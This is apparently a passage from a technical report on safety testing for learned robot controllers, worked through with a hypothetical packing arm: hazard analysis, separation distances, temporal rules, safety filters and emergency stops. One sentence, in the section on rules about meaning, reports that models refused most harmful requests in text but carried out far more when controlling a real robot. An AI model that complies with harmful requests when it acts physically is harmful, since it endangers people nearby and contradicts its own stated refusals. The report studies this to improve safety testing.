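*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation for why models struggle when the camera's viewpoint shifts. Many models output movements in a coordinate system fixed to the room, so after a shift, the same intended grasp may need quite different numbers relative to what appears in the image. MCF-Proto instead expresses movements in a local frame derived from the current observation. This seems to help, though MCF-Proto still fails in three runs out of ten.

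The test is demanding in one respect, because the models have never trained on the changed scenes. A model might do much better if its developer recorded training episodes with the camera in many positions, but the developer has to think of that change first. A cleaner who knocks the packing arm's camera bracket could cause a similar shift, and nobody could tell from the scores in the table how this particular arm would respond.

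Zhu and colleagues tested a learned controller in a real factory, on a job very like the packing arm's. The robot had to take one transparent bag of accessories from a jumbled pile in a bin and fit it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, low enough for the box to close. The engineers added light panels and fixed the box and the bin in place, so the scene varied much less than in LIBERO-Plus. They recorded 2,535 episodes, about 10 hours of data.

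Even so, the final success rates "did not meet expectations". The study doesn't give those rates, but it does give the percentage of failures of each type. For the two hardest trials, each with a pile of 30 bags, those percentages are possible only if at least 13 attempts failed in each trial. The robot therefore packed no more than about 57% of the bags correctly in either one.

### Failing the task and causing harm

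In 65% of the failed attempts at the Siemens factory, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag. These errors are expensive for a packing line, but neither is an injury. Similarly, a success rate of 9.8% with a moved camera doesn't mean the robot was dangerous in the other 90.2% of runs. The arm may have stopped short of the bowl or closed its gripper without grasping anything.

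A robot can complete its task and still cause harm. Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm moves the lamp without touching anything else, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A test that checked only whether the lamp had reached its new place would count this as a pass. They also point out that a robot that ends a task early may still be holding a load. If the packing arm stops with 5 kilograms in its gripper, it has to either put the load down or keep holding it.

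The two kinds of result fit together in a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the robot completes its task, $a$ the chance of harm in a run that succeeds, and $b$ the chance of harm in a run that fails. The chance of harm per run is then

$$H = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

LIBERO-Plus success rates give only $p$, the probability that a run succeeds. For ΔWAM, $p$ falls from 0.982 to 0.609 when the camera moves, so failures become about 22 times as common. Suppose someone is hurt in one of every 10,000 successful runs ($a$) and one of every 1,000 failed runs ($b$). Then $H$, the overall probability that a run hurts someone, rises roughly fourfold, from 1.2 to 4.5 in 10,000. But if in most failures the arm just hovers harmlessly above the belt, $b$ could be smaller than $a$, and moving the camera would make the robot less dangerous. To know which is happening, the tester needs to record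 harm separately from success in every run.

### What learned controllers do better

A fixed motion sequence would pass many of the LIBERO-Plus tests that learned controllers fail. It uses neither a camera nor written instructions, so changing them would not affect it. But if the bowl moved 10 centimetres, the arm would close its gripper on empty space every time. The newer models in the table succeed in 58% to 82% of runs when objects have been added or moved.

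The Siemens bags are a stronger example, because no two piles are alike and almost every bag needs a different grip, so no engineer could store the positions in advance. Zhu and colleagues required at least 70% success after each round before making the task harder, so their controller must have handled a good deal of variation, even if it fell short of the factory's target.

This ability could make a robot safer as well as more useful. Several of the deaths in Layne's study happened while people were clearing jams or doing similar work. A robot that can pick up a crumpled bag or free a stuck one gives people fewer reasons to go near its arm.

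Whether it does so in practice depends on how often it fails. Suppose the packing arm handles 2,000 items a day, and one in 100 arrives in a state that a fixed sequence can't deal with. A worker then has to step in 20 times a day. A learned controller that handles nine out of ten of those awkward items would need help with only two. But if it also drops or jams one in 50 of the ordinary items, the worker has to step in about 42 times in total, roughly twice as often as with the fixed sequence.

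### Written rules can surprise their makers

Programmed robots can also do things that nobody intended. Tsai and colleagues note that a robot can lose its protection even when each component works as designed. Suppose the packing arm's program has a rule that slows the arm to a quarter of its normal speed when someone enters the outer zone. Another rule treats any transfer that takes longer than three seconds as failed, opens the gripper and sends the arm back to the belt. A transfer normally takes one second, but it takes four when the arm slows down for a person, so the arm lets go of its load in mid-air while that person is nearby.

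A tester might check the slow speed with an empty gripper and the time limit with nobody around, and both rules would pass. The fault appears only when the two conditions occur together. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the programmer and the tester could both miss a faulty combination.

Wrong information can have the same effect as a wrong rule. The box in the man's hands at the Korean pepper plant may have been an example. A program can also act on information that was false from the start. On the packing arm, a worker might press the "carton replaced" button before changing the carton. The program treats the full carton as empty, so the next item lands on top of the pile and slides into the aisle.

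The two kinds of software differ more in how people find and repair such faults. Once someone suspects the three-second limit, they can find it in the code, raise it to six seconds, and check every other routine that uses it. A learned controller that drops its load when people approach may have no single line of code that causes the fault. The developers would have to collect examples, retrain the model, and run it to check whether the fault is gone and whether retraining has introduced another.

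## List the hazards and write unsafe situations as checkable rules

To notice a fault like the packing arm's three-second limit, a tester needs a written list of what must never happen around the arm. Each item must be written as a rule that software can check against a recording of the robot's movements. "The gripper must not open unless the item is above the carton or the belt" is a more useful rule than "The arm must be safe around staff", because software can check it at every instant from the joint angles and the gripper's position.

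### Who is near the arm and what could hurt them

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) notes that ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, specifies principles for identifying hazards and reducing risk. An assessor who follows it starts with what the machine is for and how people might misuse it. For the packing arm, foreseeable misuse includes a tired worker reaching past the gripper to straighten a bag or putting an 8-kilogram item on a belt meant for 5 kilograms. The assessor also considers installation, cleaning, repair and removal, because many of the recorded accidents happened outside normal operation.

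The next step is to list everyone who may be present. Besides the packers, there are night cleaners, technicians, and delivery drivers who don't know about the scanner zones. The operating domain may specify adult staff, but children will be in the aisle if the warehouse holds a family day. An arm that swings 1 metre above the floor is level with an adult's hip and a small child's head, so the same movement can bruise an adult or fracture a child's skull.

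The assessor then estimates the risk from each hazard. Suppose the gripper handles 2,000 items a day and drops one in 5,000, or two every five days. People spend 20 minutes a day in the outer zone, about 1.4% of the time, so a drop should happen while someone is there about once every six months.

That estimate is valid only if drops are unrelated to people being nearby. With the three-second limit they are related, because the arm lets go when a person slows it down. A load would fall whenever someone entered the outer zone within a window of about 1.7 seconds around the start of a transfer. With 300 people and 2,000 transfers spread evenly over the day, that would happen about 12 times a day. Multiplying the two averages would give a figure too low by a factor of about 2,000.

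### Start from a checklist or from the robot's commands

ISO 12100 lists types of hazard, including crushing, cutting, electric shock, burns, noise and awkward posture. The assessor asks where the packing arm could cause each one. Under crushing, for example, the assessor would list the gap between the arm and the carton stand. This is a good way to find hazards built into the equipment. An assessor using it might have found the steel pole in the 1984 die-casting accident, because the pole's position made it dangerous.

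Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards by examining the commands that control a machine. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, apply it to a cell where a robot arm carries small metal parts between a workbench and a spot welder. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a hazard if given, or not given, in a particular situation. Finally, they work out how each could come about. Two unsafe control actions in the welding cell were the arm moving while something obstructs the cell and the arm stopping before it reaches its target.

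For the packing arm, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Command | Unsafe to give it when | Unsafe to omit or delay it when |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the carton | Someone is reaching into the carton | A heavy item is hanging over the aisle |
| Open the gripper | The item is still over the aisle | The gripper has caught a sleeve |
| Stop | A sudden halt would throw the load | A person has entered the inner zone |
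| Resume | A worker who cleared a jam is still within reach | Staff would climb in to restart the arm by hand |

The "resume" row describes the driverless forklift that killed a worker in 2015 after he removed the obstruction. An assessor with a checklist would write down "crushing by the forks" but might never ask when the forklift is allowed to start again. An analyst who looked only at commands could miss a sharp edge on the carton stand or a worn power cable, because no command causes either. The checklist is quicker, so it makes sense to do it first and then go through the commands.

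The table also works for a learned controller, because it describes commands and situations, not code. But a vision-language-action model outputs a stream of small movements and may never issue a command labeled "open the gripper", so the tester has to define that event from the recording, for example as the moment when the gap between the fingers becomes more than 5 millimetres wider than the item.

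### Write a distance as a rule

The simplest rules compare a measurement with a limit. For an arm that must stop before anyone reaches it, ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots gives a minimum gap, called the protective separation distance:

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose the packing arm is moving at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. An adult walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed engineers conventionally assume. In the last column, a child running at 3 metres per second replaces the adult.

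| Term | Meaning | Adult (m) | Child (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves while it reacts | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while it stops | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.05 | 0.05 |
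| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $S$ | Total | 1.05 | 1.61 |

For the adult, $S_h$ is 1.6 metres per second times 0.4 seconds. The resulting rule is that the arm must start stopping as soon as the gap shrinks to 1.05 metres. Every extra 0.1 seconds the electronics take to react adds 26 centimetres to that distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

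If the warehouse sets the limit at 1.05 metres and the child runs in, the gap is 56 centimetres too short. In the worst case, where the sensor errors use up the whole of their allowance and the arm brakes steadily, the two meet about 0.23 seconds after the child crosses the limit. The arm is then still moving at more than half its speed. The robot has obeyed its rule perfectly. Whoever wrote the rule assumed a walking adult, so that assumption belongs next to the number in the test report. (Some arms are allowed to touch people as long as the force stays below a limit, which testers have to measure on the physical robot.)

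A rule can also combine several measurements. One of Lesage and Alexander's hazards is that the arm exceeds its speed limit while it is close to someone or something. They don't record only yes or no. At each moment $t$, the monitoring software gives "near" and "fast" a value between 0 and 1, takes the lower of the two, and keeps the highest result from the whole run:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \, \min\big(\text{near}(t),\ \text{fast}(t)\big)$$

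Suppose anything within 0.5 metres counts fully as near, and the score falls steadily to zero at 0.7 metres. An arm well over its speed limit that passes 0.6 metres from a worker then scores 0.5. The tester can see that this run came close to a hazard, which a plain pass would not show.

Lesage and Alexander warn that turning a sentence into a formula can introduce mistakes, so they test each rule on invented recordings for which they already know the right answer. They also prefer false alarms to missed hazards. For example, their simulation had no physics model, so it counted any contact as a collision, however gentle.

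### Write an order of events as a rule

Some actions are safe or unsafe depending on what happened before. If a packet of peanuts splits in the packing arm's gripper, the next item is in danger even though the arm's speed and position are normal. A typical rule for a household robot or a laboratory is "no contact with a clean surface until the tool is washed". Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic:

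$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{dirty} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{touch}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{washed})\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and $\neg$ means "not". $\mathbf{W}$ is a weak form of "until". The robot must not touch a clean surface until it has washed the tool, and if it never washes the tool, it must never touch a clean surface.

Such a rule is easy to get wrong. A programmer might write only "not touch until washed", with the ordinary, strong "until", which requires the washing to happen eventually. On four invented recordings, this short version gets two right and two wrong. It correctly passes a robot that washes a dirty tool and then touches the table, and correctly fails one that touches the table without washing the tool. But it also fails a robot that leaves the dirty tool in the sink and touches nothing, which is harmless, because the tool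 is never washed. And it passes a robot that washes the tool, dirties it again and then touches the table, because the rule stops applying after the first wash.

SafeManip, a benchmark that Tsai and colleagues discuss, contains a rule of this kind about contaminated tools. Safety Chip, another system they describe, tracks temporal rules while a robot works and rejects any high-level action that would break one. Both need accurate information about whether the tool is dirty. SafeManip gets this information from its simulator, and Safety Chip treats the information it receives as correct.

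A physical robot has to find out for itself what state its tools are in, and it may record an interrupted wash as finished or confuse two similar tools. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is called away while rinsing it. Later, someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera can't show whether any paint is left. They think the restriction on using the cloth should stay in force until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean, and that a log entry marked "cleaned" is not enough. They propose testing this by presenting the robot with the same final scene each time, varying whether the cleaning was checked, interrupted or merely logged, and measuring how much paint ends up on white fabric.

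Learned controllers have done poorly when researchers checked them against temporal rules in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports figures from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated runs against such rules. Controllers that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. Since fewer than 10% of episodes were failures, the robot must have completed its task unsafely in at least 8% of all episodes. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. However, almost any robot would break a strict enough rule, so these figures don't show how many runs would have hurt someone.

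### Write a rule about meaning

To apply the rule "Don't carry water above electronics," which specifies no distance or order of events, a robot has to know that a cup is full of water and that a flat grey object is a laptop. If the robot handles only six objects, an engineer can list the forbidden pairs. An ordinary kitchen has too many to list, so researchers now use vision-language models (AI systems that take in both images and text) to interpret such rules.

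Brunke and colleagues built a semantic safety filter that does this for a robot arm. Tsai and colleagues report that, in physical experiments, the filter restricted the arm differently when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. The filter also blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well AI models understand physical danger. The original version drew on real scenes and hospital injury reports. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), with examples such as a box too heavy to lift and hot coffee that nobody should hand to a child. Its three parts cover injuries, the limits of a particular robot's body, and danger that develops during a video. In the injury part, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025),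 the model reads about a situation and picks the most likely injury. It then judges whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk, and how severe an injury would be after that action.

The models did worst when they had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and an image together, which is when the packing arm would need them most. *ARC* (2026) reports that all the leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the stated constraints at least 30% of the time in this situation. These three models are now more than a year old. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newer robot-reasoning model follows safety instructions and notices people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models.

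The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026. It is designed for robots in which a reasoning model plans and a vision-language-action model carries out the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to move, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. On the packing arm, the model should refuse to lift a 12-kilogram crate, and should ask if it can't read the weight on the label. A high score would not make the model a safety function. Google's models can stop work when someone comes close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

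A model can also state a rule correctly and still break it when controlling a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites the RoboHarm experiment, in which six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests when they answered in text, but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. Asking the packing arm's model whether it would throw a bag at someone would therefore tell a tester little about what the arm would do.

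Using a language model to judge the results is risky too. In another study that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, an AI judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe runs, either calling them safe or picking out the wrong step. So it is better to turn the rule into a measurement once the objects are known. For the water rule, the check could be that a cup with anything in it never comes within 10 centimetres of the laptop's outline, seen from above. A person or a model still has to identify the laptop, but the check then requires only simple geometry.

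### When the robot misreads the scene

CORE, the system that works out from camera images where a robot should not go, makes this translation while the robot is moving. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) gave it four spatial words to use in its rules: on, near, around and between. A vision-language model can mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, or the space between traffic cones in a row. Other software finds those objects in the image and projects them onto a floor grid of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations that fall in it are safe. A separate controller then keeps the robot inside the safe squares.

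In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues steered a robot towards a forbidden place 30 times, in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. CORE prevented 28 of these violations, and ordinary obstacle avoidance prevented none. Rules that a language model had written in advance, without seeing the place, prevented only five. Fixed rules worked very well when whoever wrote them knew the site. When the researchers gave the system the correct rules for each site beforehand, it prevented 29 violations.

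In laboratory tests on a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of the 15 runs that should have gone ahead and 13 of the 15 that it should have blocked. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model was too cautious and stopped the robot from taking a safe route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries.

The model was also slow. It needed 4.1 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers about 4 metres in that time. In some of the simulated failures, the model found the right rule only after the robot had broken it. Even on 100 still images, it correctly identified only 85% of the unsafe regions.

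### The cord around the pitcher

A rule can also be about the wrong thing. For the lamp with its cord caught on a glass pitcher, an engineer might have written "keep the arm at least 5 centimetres from the pitcher". The robot could obey this rule and still cause the accident. Measuring the arm's position more precisely would not help, because the rule leaves out the cord that creates the danger.

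Tsai and colleagues distinguish four ways this could go wrong. The robot may not detect that the cord passes through the handle. It may detect this but fail to predict that the cord will tighten. It may predict the tightening but have no rule that forbids the movement, or it may have the right rule and fail to follow it. Each failure needs a different fix, so the recording has to include what the robot detected and predicted about the cord as well as how it moved. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, they want it to look from another angle or ask before it moves the lamp.

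A tester could write a better rule in two parts. The first part says that the pitcher must not tilt by more than 5 degrees or slide by more than 1 centimetre. This is the better part for judging a test because it covers a tug from a cord, a tablecloth or anything else nobody thought of, but the pitcher may already be falling by the time it exceeds either limit. The second part forbids the robot from moving an object while a cord connects that object to something fragile. The robot can check this before it moves anything, which makes this part better for preventing the accident, though it covers only the cause that someone foresaw.

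Tsai and colleagues suggest testing whether the robot accounts for the cord by running the same request twice, with the lamp and the pitcher in the same places and only the cord's route changed. If the robot behaves identically both times, it either failed to detect the change or did not act on it. The packing arm needs a similar test for bags with straps, since a strap looped around the next item on the belt could drag that item into the aisle.

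### Hazards written by language models

Few assessors would think of a looped strap, and a robot that accepts any spoken request has far more such combinations than the packing arm. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) argues that people can't list them all by hand and presents a system in which a language model helps.

ARGOS starts from an instruction, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. It picks out the important words and looks up their physical attributes in a collection of expert-written rules. "Child" is linked to unpredictable, sudden sideways movement, and "delivery" to the need to keep the load steady. A language model then works out how up to three such factors could combine to hurt someone. For example, the child darts in front of the robot, the robot brakes hard, and the soup spills and scalds the child. Finally, the model writes a safety requirement that fits the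 robot's hardware and the relevant standards, in this case that the robot must limit how hard it brakes when carrying something hot.

A robot that stops abruptly can spill the liquid it carries. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted far less. The extra 0.14 seconds adds at least 22 centimetres to the separation distance for a walking adult, so a requirement to brake gently also changes the distance rule. If an assessor accepted ARGOS's requirement without enlarging the scanner zone, the risk of a scald would fall but the risk of a collision would rise.

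ARGOS produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. They gave ARGOS 7.26 out of 10 for finding rare or hidden risks. A language model with no special help got 6.43, and one that reasoned step by step got 5.29, partly because it repeated itself, describing the risk of slipping six times for one hot-water delivery. ARGOS's lead over the plain model is small compared with the spread of the scores, and could easily be due to chance if each method supplied about a third of the sample.

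The AI judge's scores were about 1.5 points higher than the reviewers', and it rated the repetitive step-by-step answers above the plain ones. That matters because Chen and colleagues relied on an AI judge alone to score the finished safety requirements. More seriously, all these scores are for hazards that ARGOS produced, so they don't measure how many it missed, which is what an assessor most needs to know. A better trial would give ARGOS the job descriptions of robots that have already injured people and count how many of the accidents it predicts.

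Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant to experts, and that seems the right use for now. A person would need about 61 hours to check 365 scenarios at ten minutes each, so ARGOS saves less work than the number of scenarios suggests. It is safest for assessors to finish their own list before they read the one from ARGOS, because people who start from a long and plausible list may stop looking for what isn't on it.

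## Make the robot obey the rules while it runs

An assessor's list protects people only if some part of the robot enforces it. The packing arm's most important rule is to stop before anyone comes within its reach, and the safety function enforces this. Engineers keep that function separate from the packing software because the software changes often and sometimes crashes. Zhu and colleagues went through three versions of their controller in one factory trial. If the stop had been part of the same software, they would have had to recheck it after every round of training.

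The safety function is usually a very short fixed program that stops the arm if anything is in the inner zone. So people who say fixed rules keep robots safe are partly right, but those rules are in the safety controller, not the packing software.

### From the scanner to the motors

Suppose a packer steps into the inner zone while the arm is moving at 1 metre per second. The scanner sweeps a laser beam across the floor and times the reflections. After two sweeps show an object in the zone, the scanner switches off the voltage on its two output wires, which stops the arm. A cut cable also removes the voltage, so the arm stops then too.

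The safety logic, a small controller separate from the packing computer, detects the loss of voltage and orders the drives to brake. By then about 0.1 seconds have passed, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. Meanwhile, the logic checks that the joints are slowing as they should. If they are, the motors stay powered and hold the arm still. If they aren't, or if the arm later drifts, the logic cuts power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires this kind of monitoring whenever a stop leaves the motors powered.

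ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires engineers to specify each safety function in writing before they build it. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, the specification must include the event that triggers the function, the permitted response time, what happens if the power fails, and the conditions for a restart.

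The death beside the driverless forklift in 2015 showed that the restart condition needs particular care. If the packing arm resumes once the scanner has detected no one in the inner zone for three seconds, it could injure a technician crouching out of view behind the carton stand. It may be better to require someone to press a button outside the zone before the arm restarts.

### How reliable the stop has to be

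ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function in performance levels from a to e. Each level covers a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act when needed. The ranges in the middle column come from IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, and the last column converts them into years of non-stop running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between dangerous failures |
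|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The 1,000-year figure describes a large group of machines, not how long a single scanner will last. If 1,000 packing arms with level d stops ran all year, we would expect between one and nine of the stops to fail dangerously. A failed stop leads to an injury only if someone walks in before anyone notices the fault.

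Engineers estimate the figure from four properties listed in *PL Parameters*, by the sensor maker Keyence: the circuit's layout, how long its parts last before failing dangerously, the share of dangerous faults that self-tests detect, and the protection against a single cause disabling everything at once.

Suppose the stop has one channel, a single chain from sensor to motor switch, which fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 3.8 failures per million hours, or level b. Now add a second channel that can stop the arm by itself, and self-tests that catch 90% of dangerous faults in either channel. Over 20 years, the chance that a given channel has a hidden fault climbs to about 6%, and averages about 3%. On a cautious count, the stop fails whenever one channel breaks while the other has a hidden fault:

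$$2 \times 0.032 \times 3.8 \times 10^{-6} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

If 2% of failures also affect both channels at once, for instance because water gets into the cabinet, the total rises to about 3.2 in 10 million. That is level d, even though the parts alone would reach only level b. Different calculation methods can give somewhat different values (ISO, 2026).

The figure applies only to the specified function. A level e interlock on the gate at the Michigan die-casting plant would not have saved the operator, who probably got in without opening it. A level e scanner stop on the packing arm does not protect anyone from an item that falls from the gripper. If an engineer has set the inner zone for walking adults, even a very reliable stop will come too late for a running child.

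The figure also covers only parts that break at random. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a programming error, recurs whenever the same conditions recur and can't be predicted from component lifetimes. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition therefore requires a plan for preventing such failures, but its software chapter has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A learned person detector could miss people in grey clothes even when every chip in it works, and an engineer who calculated a performance level from the chips alone would not find the fault.

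### Limits, fallbacks and filters

The stop protects people who come too close. A learned controller can also move the robot badly when nobody has triggered the scanner, so engineers add more protection between its commands and the motors.

The simplest rule to enforce while the robot runs is a hard limit on speed and force. For example, the drives might limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second, whatever speed the controller commands. At that speed, the arm has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1 metre per second. The limit relies on the arm's own sensors, so it works even if every camera fails to detect a person. But each movement can take up to four times as long, and a slow arm can still press someone against a wall or push a sharp object into them.

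A monitor lets the learned controller work at full speed until waiting any longer could make a safe response impossible, then switches to a simpler controller that engineers trust. On the packing arm, the trusted controller might brake and hold the load. Suppose the arm is moving towards the carton stand at 1 metre per second and the monitor checks it 20 times a second. The arm travels 5 centimetres between checks, 10 while the system reacts and 15 while it brakes, so the monitor has to switch if the gap at any check is under 30 centimetres. If it didn't switch at 28 centimetres, the gap would be 23 centimetres by the next check, and the arm needs 25 to stop.

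A filter doesn't take over. It changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot in a safe region, so the learned controller can often finish its task. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which measures how much safety margin remains and is negative when the robot is in an unsafe state. The filter picks the command closest to the original that satisfies

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

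Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number the engineer chooses. The margin can shrink no faster than $\alpha$ times what is left, so it never drops below zero.

Take the arm moving in a straight line at speed $v$ towards a post that is a distance $g$ away, with brakes that can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second squared. Its margin is the gap minus the braking distance:

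$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If $u$ is the acceleration that the controller asks for, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The packing arm slows from 1 metre per second to rest in 0.3 seconds, so $b$ is 3.33 and the braking distance is 15 centimetres. Let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. When the arm is moving at 1 metre per second with a gap of 65 centimetres, the filter lets it keep its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, the arm has to brake at half strength or harder if the gap is 40 centimetres, and fully if it is 15 centimetres. If the learned controller is already braking hard enough, the filter doesn't change its command.

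This is a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the equations match the real arm and its surroundings. Suppose the filter calculates a gap of 15 centimetres and brakes fully. If the camera has placed the post 5 centimetres too far away, the real gap is 10 centimetres. If the arm also takes 0.1 seconds to respond, it covers those 10 centimetres before it starts to slow and reaches the post at full speed. If a heavy load has also weakened its braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need another 20 centimetres to stop.

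Each kind of protection depends on different assumptions:

| Protection | What it must sense | What must be true of the motion | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | The arm's own joints and motors | Contact at the limit is harmless, including contact with the load | Enough for the drives to correct an excess |
| Monitor with a trusted fallback | The arm and anything it could hit | The fallback works with the present load and surroundings | Enough to notice, switch and finish the fallback |
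| Filter | The position, shape and movement of each hazard | The arm responds to commands as the equations predict | Enough that a safe command still exists at every step |

### A filter on a real arm

We need experiments to learn how much a filter helps when these assumptions hold only roughly. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a filter on a small tabletop arm controlled by π0.5, the model from the Siemens trial. The arm had to do jobs such as placing a sugar cube in a cup while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. A camera tracked the hazard's position. Software enclosed the gripper, wrist and forearm in five imaginary egg-shaped volumes and the hazard in a sixth. The filter altered each of the model's commands to keep the arm's volumes away from the hazard.

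The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the job in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. The filter made the arm much safer and somewhat less useful, though 16 runs are too few to give a precise rate. Three contacts would still be far too many if the hazard were a person's hand.

Agarwal simulated 624 episodes for each of six patterns of hazard movement. The filter reduced the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed the hazard from 66% to 27%. Any shift of more than 1 millimetre counted as a disturbance, so many were slight.

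Better cameras would have prevented only some of the remaining failures. In one test, with the hazard moving 30 centimetres away, the robot disturbed it in 22% of runs when the filter relied on camera images and in 18% when the filter was given the hazard's exact shape and movement. The filter did not guard the elbow or upper arm, it only approximated how the rest of the arm would move, and its equations did not include the hazard's speed. In six of the 624 runs with camera images, the filter protected the wrong object because a vision-language model had misnamed the hazard.

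When the filter could not find a safe command, it carried out the learned controller's original one. That may be acceptable beside a bottle in a laboratory, but it removes the protection when the danger is greatest. On the packing arm, the filter should instead hand over to a trusted fallback. Agarwal also proposes adding a fallback.

Learned filters have trouble with perception too. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the robot collided in 46% to 72% of runs on two tasks when the filter had to locate obstacles from images. Adding a filter therefore doesn't justify removing the packing arm's scanner. A filter can reduce how often the arm needs its emergency protection, but it may share a camera and a computer with the controller it is meant to restrain, as Agarwal's did, and if that computer freezes, both stop working.

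### When stopping does the harm

All these protections depend on a safe fallback, which for the packing arm is usually stopping. But stopping can also hurt people. The Michigan die-casting robot kept pressing on its operator's chest after it stalled. Moving again can be just as dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her.

Tsai and colleagues imagine a delivery robot whose usual stop is harmless when its container is empty but, when the container is full, throws the contents at whoever has stepped into the robot's path. In a water-carrying experiment they cite, a fast stop tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and a slightly slower one tilted it by 5.3 degrees.

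If the packing arm carried hot coffee, it would need more distance to stop without spilling. Under steady braking at 3.33 metres per second squared, the surface of a liquid tilts by about 19 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the coffee would rise about 1.4 centimetres at the front edge, so a mug filled to within a centimetre of the rim would spill. Braking at 1 metre per second squared keeps the rise to about 4 millimetres, but the arm then takes one second and half a metre to stop, and the separation distance for a walking adult grows from 1.05 metres to 2.52. A robot that serves coffee at full speed therefore has to detect people much earlier than one that packs bags. If somebody appears too close for a gentle stop, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to avoid the person first and then limit the spill.

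Cutting the power can be worse than braking hard. A vacuum gripper drops its load when the pump stops. A spring-closed gripper keeps hold of the load, but may also keep hold of someone's sleeve. EU law requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a power failure must not make the machine drop or eject anything it is holding. On the packing arm, engineers can meet both requirements with joint brakes and a suitable gripper.

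The problem is harder for a two-legged robot because its motors have to work constantly to keep it upright. If a 60-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass falls by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms moving at 1 metre per second has only 5 joules of kinetic energy. A 1.7-metre-tall robot can also land on someone standing well beyond its normal reach.

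A humanoid could crouch or sit down before it switches off, but that stop is safe only if its motors, sensors and balance software keep working. The packing arm's safety function can work entirely without the task software, while a humanoid's may have to depend on some of the most complicated software in the machine, which may be learned.

### What the standards and the law require

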